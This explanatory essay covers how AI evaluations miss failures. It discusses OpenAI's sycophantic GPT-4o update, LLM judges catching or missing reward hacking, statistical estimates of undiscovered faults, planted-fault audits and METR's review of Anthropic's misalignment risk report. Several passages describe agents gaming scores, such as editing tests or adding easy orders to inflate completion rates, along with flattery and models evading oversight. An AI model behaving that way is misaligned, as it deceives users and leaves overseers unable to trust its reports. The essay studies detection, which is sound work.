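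- *Expert testing.* Experienced staff talked to the model to get a feel for it. Besides the general sense that something was slightly off, some were concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI had to weigh good test results against a vague impression. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were a poor check on this fault. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests used the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval, so a larger A/B test might only have strengthened the case for release.

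Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the case that day, thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine, and if this happened with most updates, their unease was weak evidence. A tester who identified the problem as sycophancy would have been far more useful, because OpenAI could then have written a quick test for it, such as asking the model's opinion of an obviously bad plan.

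Wider use exposed the fault quickly. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday its monitoring and user feedback had revealed the problem. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the fault reached a great many people even in those few days.

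OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its checks before each release, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was an impression and the A/B tests looked good. The new evaluations should catch sycophancy if it returns. The rule about impressions is more likely to help with the next fault that has no test, but only if a tester notices it.

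### Do stronger judges need fewer instructions?

Claude Opus 4.6, which rated the git command as routine, is no longer among the strongest models. Better judges may notice failures that were not described to them, and some results from 2026 support this.

Zhong and colleagues asked several models to find cheating on ImpossibleBench, first with general instructions and then with six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope. The examples helped the weakest judge, GPT-4o mini, whose AUC for ranking cheating runs above honest ones rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.967 without the examples and 0.926 with them. At a cutoff that wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the share of cheating it caught fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have narrowed its search to particular tricks.

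A strong judge may therefore do better without a list of examples. But even the general instructions told it to look for cheating and said that changing the tests, one of the main ways to cheat on this benchmark, is never acceptable. So the experiment didn't test whether the judge would recognise a fault nobody had mentioned.

The most impressive figures also come from judges that were told what to look for. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), researchers planted groups of messages in conversations to bring about harmful behaviour, then asked models to find them. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations, without knowing how many had been planted. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all 1,779 conversations for which it gave an answer, but refused the other 741.

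Judges did much worse when they knew the general kind of fault but not its particular forms. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 coding conversations, about half of which contained one or more of 54 kinds of reward hacking. The models had to find the hacks without seeing the list of kinds. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45 out of 100 when it saw one conversation at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. Judges often excused a hack because the user in the conversation had accepted the result, much as OpenAI took users' approval as a good sign.

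Seeing several conversations together helped here too, raising GPT-5.2's score to 63 and Claude Opus 4.5's by even more. These models are now about a year old, so newer ones would probably score higher. Newer models may still benefit from comparison, since seeing how other agents handled similar work gives a judge some idea of what is normal.

The most direct test is *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026), which compared a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, with a more capable one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An agent had to check a set of orders against delivery records. Its visible score was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. The judges' instructions described both tricks.

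Gemini, the more capable judge, did better on these known tricks. It caught 9 of 14 cheating runs and wrongly flagged 1 of 35 honest failures. Llama caught only 4 cheating runs with the same instructions. With different instructions it caught 13, but also flagged 20 of the honest failures.

Kezendirane then tried a trick that the instructions did not describe. Suppose the task lists four orders and the agent completes two, for a score of 50%. If it adds two easy orders from outside the task and completes those as well, its score becomes

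4 / 6 ≈ 67%

although it has made no further progress on the task. Gemini flagged none of the first five runs that used this trick, and none of 25 more in a repeat of the experiment. It missed them even when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without corresponding real progress. Gemini usually saw what had happened, since 82 of its 100 explanations in the repeat mentioned the extra orders. It just didn't treat them as manipulation.

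Llama flagged all 25 runs in the repeat. It flagged none of 25 similar honest failures when it worked from the plain log of actions. But all its explanations for the flags were wrong. With the plain log, it always claimed that the agent had removed required orders, which had not happened. A reviewer who checked that claim would have found it false and might well have dismissed a correct alarm.

Gemini's verdict has some justification, because the agent did complete the extra orders, and some people would call that misplaced effort rather than cheating. The experiment shows that a judge can be better at recognising known tricks without being better at recognising a new one. It doesn't show that the strongest models of late 2026 would make the same mistake, because it used a single invented task and one scripted version of the trick, and Flash-Lite is a light model that ran with minimal reasoning.

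Kezendirane suggests giving the judge more time to reason, or having it recalculate the score without the suspicious action. Nobody has yet tested either remedy on this task. In the example, removing the two extra orders would lower the score from 67% back to 50%, which would expose the trick even if nobody had described it. The judge would still have to pick the right action to remove, and recalculating would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery, which had no score to recalculate.

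## Can evaluators estimate how much they have missed?

Evaluators can sometimes estimate how many failures their tests never triggered or their judges never recognised, or how often those failures occur. They do this with methods that ecologists and medical researchers developed for drawing conclusions from samples.

### When every test passes

If an evaluator runs 100,000 independent tests and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that each test's chance *p* of finding one is no higher than about 3 in 100,000. The chance that all the tests miss is (1 - *p*)^100,000, which is 5% when *p* is about 3 in 100,000 and shrinks as *p* rises. Statisticians call this limit the *rule of three*, because after *n* tests without a failure it is about 3/*n*.

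A low upper limit on the failure rate can still allow many failures. On a service with a billion messages a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 30,000 failures a day. To show that the rate was below one failure a day, an evaluator would need about three billion tests without a failure.

The limit also applies to *p*, which combines the chance *t* of triggering the failure with the chance *r* of recognising it. The limit on *t* alone is

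3 / (n × r)

The limit doubles to 6 in 100,000 if the judge recognises half of the failures, and rises to 3 in 1,000 if it recognises one in a hundred. In Kezendirane's experiment, Gemini flagged none of the runs that used the unfamiliar trick. If a judge never recognises a failure, passing any number of tests sets no limit on how often that failure happens.

The tests have to be independent too. An evaluator might produce 100,000 tests by rewording each of 100 seeds 1,000 times. If all the rewordings of a seed pass or fail together, the evaluator has effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.003%.

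Most importantly, the limit holds only for inputs like those tested. If all the tests are in English and 10% of real requests are in other languages, the model could fail on every one of those requests without failing a test. The true failure rate would then be 10%, over 3,000 times the limit.

### Failures that appeared only once

An evaluator who has found some failures can use them to estimate the chance of finding a new kind. Say that 10,000 tests revealed 40 types of failure, and that 12 of those types appeared exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimator*, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime codebreaking, puts the chance that the next test reveals a new type at

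12 / 10,000 = 0.12%

Of the 10,000 tests, 12 showed a type of failure that appeared in none of the other 9,999. About the same share of future tests, or roughly one in 830, should therefore show a type that hasn't been seen before.

This doesn't reveal how many types remain. There could be 12 that each occur once in 10,000 tests, or 1,200 that each occur once in a million. Ecologists estimate the number with a formula called *Chao1*, which also uses the types that appeared exactly twice. If there are six of those, the estimated number of undiscovered types is

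12² / (2 × 6) = 12

which makes 52 in total. This is best treated as a minimum, because a great many very rare types can leave almost no trace in a sample.

Both estimates depend on what the evaluator counts as one type. If the evaluator merges the 12 single failures into four broader types with three failures each, no type has appeared just once. The estimated chance of finding a new type then drops from 0.12% to zero, although the test results are the same.

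### Counting paths like species

In fuzzing, software can sort the results into types automatically. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treats each test input as an animal that an ecologist has caught. The input's species is the path it takes through the program and whether the program crashes. Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used JPEG library, with AddressSanitizer checking for memory errors. The table shows the number of paths found and the estimated total at three points. The first two totals follow from Böhme's estimates that AFL had found 77.6% and 97.9% of the paths it could reach.

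| Time | Inputs tested | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 4,944 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | about 5,100 | about 5,200 |
| 7 days | 973 million | 5,392 | 5,408 |

An estimate of the total can be close even when it is a poor guide to how much testers have missed. After a day, the estimated total was only about 4% below the final total. But it implied that about 100 paths remained, and AFL found nearly 300 more by the end of the week.

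The Good-Turing estimate was more useful for deciding when to stop. After 12 hours, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance was about 0.8 in a million. AFL showed only the time since it last found a new path, which is a poor guide. At 24 hours, that time was 31 seconds, although Böhme's estimate implied an average wait of 15 minutes between new paths.

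AFL found no crashes all week. Because any crash would count as a new species, the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it reveals a new species. Böhme therefore uses the Good-Turing estimate as an upper limit on the *residual risk*, the chance that the next test exposes a fault when no earlier test has. After the first day, the rule of three would give a limit about 30 times lower, so Good-Turing is the more cautious choice here.

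However, both calculations assume that the chance of each outcome stays the same from one test to the next. AFL changes those chances whenever it adds a seed to its queue. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), a later paper on the same approach, treats this *adaptive bias* as a problem that researchers still need to correct. The effect of the bias shows up in Böhme's forecasts of how much of libjpeg-turbo's code AFL would run. Eight of the 11 forecasts were within one percentage point. But ten minutes into the run, when coverage was 70.5%, the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, and coverage reached 83.3%.

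A stuck fuzzer could produce an especially misleading estimate. When Herrera and colleagues started from a near-empty file, their fuzzers ran less than 2% of the code in Poppler. A fuzzer stuck like this repeats the same few paths, so few paths appear only once and the search looks almost complete.

Böhme notes that all these estimates cover only the inputs AFL can generate from its seeds and mutations. They would leave out a bug in dav1d that appears only when the setting its fuzzer always left at zero is nonzero. Attackers also don't choose inputs the way a fuzzer does. A fuzzer may be very unlikely to produce a video frame with 65,536 slices, but an attacker who knows about the flaw in FFmpeg can write one.

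### Comparing two teams

Another method from ecology, *capture-recapture*, compares two separate searches. If one red team finds 30 failures in a model, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists, then the second team found 40% of the first team's failures. Assuming that it also found 40% of all the failures, the total is

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams found 42 different failures, so about 18 remain.

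Now suppose that the teams work from the same threat taxonomy and the same published prompts. They still find 30 and 24 failures, but 20 are on both lists. The estimate becomes

30 × 24 / 20 = 36

The teams have found 34 of these, so only two seem to remain. The model hasn't changed, and the teams know about eight fewer failures than before, yet their search looks much closer to complete.

The estimate can be too low even if the teams share no assumptions, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 30 easy failures and 30 hard ones, and each team has an 80% chance of finding any given easy failure and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one. On average, each team finds 27 failures, and 19.5 are on both lists. The estimate is then about 37 instead of 60, because the teams rarely find the same hard failure.

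Very different teams cause the opposite error. If one team specialises in cybersecurity and the other in medical advice, they might find only three of the same failures, and the estimate would rise to 240. Evaluators who want to find more failures should probably still choose different teams, but they can't then assume the formula's estimate is accurate.

Failures that neither team could find don't affect the calculation. The model might have another thousand failures in a language that nobody on either team speaks, and the teams would still find 30 and 24, with 12 in common.

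### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

These methods treat each test as a pass or a fail. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it shows a particular behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of prompts.

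They convert each elicitation probability *q* into a score:

score = -log(-log q)

Among the highest-scoring prompts, the score tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^-6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of about 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase:

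| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

An evaluator who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. The trend would still show that a user with 100,000 similar prompts was likely to have one that produced a failure after several dozen attempts.

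Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing time, they mostly calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their settings, some of which started from only 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Many of the probabilities were so small that even an error this large would make little practical difference.

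A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error, since it could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

In a second experiment, models with different standing instructions answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the sample made the bad answer more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, because the sample contains no failure to act on.

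For a known failure, this approach can forecast much rarer events than OpenAI's deployment simulations, which aren't designed to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. But someone has to name the behaviour first, so the method can't estimate how many unknown kinds of failure remain. It also assumes that prompts after release come from the same distribution as the test prompts, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working. Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about a thousand times as many prompts as they sampled, while a popular model receives billions of requests. They suggest repeating the forecasts after release with real requests, which would let a developer account for changes in how people use the model.

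### What planted faults can measure

Evaluators can measure how often they miss a fault if somebody plants some and keeps a list. Suppose a developer plants 20 faults in a system, and the evaluators find 15 of them, or 75%, along with 30 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the number of real faults is

30 / 0.75 = 40

and ten remain. But if the evaluators find only 30% of real faults, there are 100 and 70 remain. The experiment with planted faults can't show which of these is right.

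A few successes are weak evidence of a high detection rate, even for faults exactly like the planted ones. An evaluator with a chance *d* of finding each fault finds all *k* planted faults with probability d^k. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor identified all three saboteurs. An auditor with a *d* of only 37% would do that 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the result supports only the claim that *d* is above about 37%. To show with the same confidence that *d* is at least 95%, an auditor would have to find 59 planted faults without missing one.

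Planted faults also differ from real ones in ways that affect detection. In AuditBench, a tool's usefulness depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the planted behaviour into the model. More fundamentally, somebody has to think of a fault before planting it. The people who plant faults often read the same research as the evaluators, so they tend to choose kinds of fault that the evaluators already suspect. An auditor who catches every planted saboteur may still miss a fault that nobody thought to plant, such as a model answering English questions in Russian.

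Planted faults are better for exposing a bad method than for proving that a good one will catch everything. If auditors miss an obvious planted fault, their method is too weak for faults of that kind, and they have little reason to trust it with subtler ones.

Real failures that evaluators initially missed can serve the same purpose without anyone having to invent them. After Anthropic found the case of unauthorised access that its first search had missed, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in that step. This process found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

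By the same formula, four successes out of four show only that the scan catches more than about 47% of such incidents. All four came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside company, in which a configuration error had connected the model to the internet. The scan may be less reliable for incidents that left different traces.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The difficulty of estimating what a test would miss is central to the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). One section concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. This conclusion partly depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to evade Anthropic's oversight on purpose. If a model can't hide its misbehaviour, finding none is good evidence that it rarely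 misbehaves.

Anthropic also reasons from planted faults. Citing its experience with training processes deliberately designed to produce bad behaviour, it argues that severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment is "somewhat unlikely" in its current models. It separately claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight routes to catastrophe it considered cover enough of the risk. No statistical method described here could confirm that claim, because the tests provide no data about routes that nobody considered.

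In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

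A simple calculation shows why doubts about detection matter so much. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 20% suspicion that a model has a serious hidden fault. The tests would catch such a fault with probability *s* and never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the remaining suspicion is

0.2 × (1 - s) / (0.2 × (1 - s) + 0.8)

If *s* is 90%, the suspicion falls to 2.4%. If *s* is 50%, it falls to 11%, and if *s* is 10%, it falls only to 18%. A reviewer who doesn't know *s* can't tell how reassuring the clean result is, and needs some other reason to believe the risk is low.

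Limited capabilities can provide that reason, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect whatever its aims. Evaluators still have to measure those capabilities well, and the argument weakens as models improve.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic made no redactions, and they did not change their conclusions during its check.

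METR had reached similar conclusions before. In a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities, but thought the evaluations could have missed some misaligned reasoning. In a May review of Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research, METR (2026) again accepted that the risk was very low but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this.

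Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the problem extends well beyond one company. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable models would try to escape human control, and Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently set an upper bound on the risk even for the next few months. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those benchmarks.
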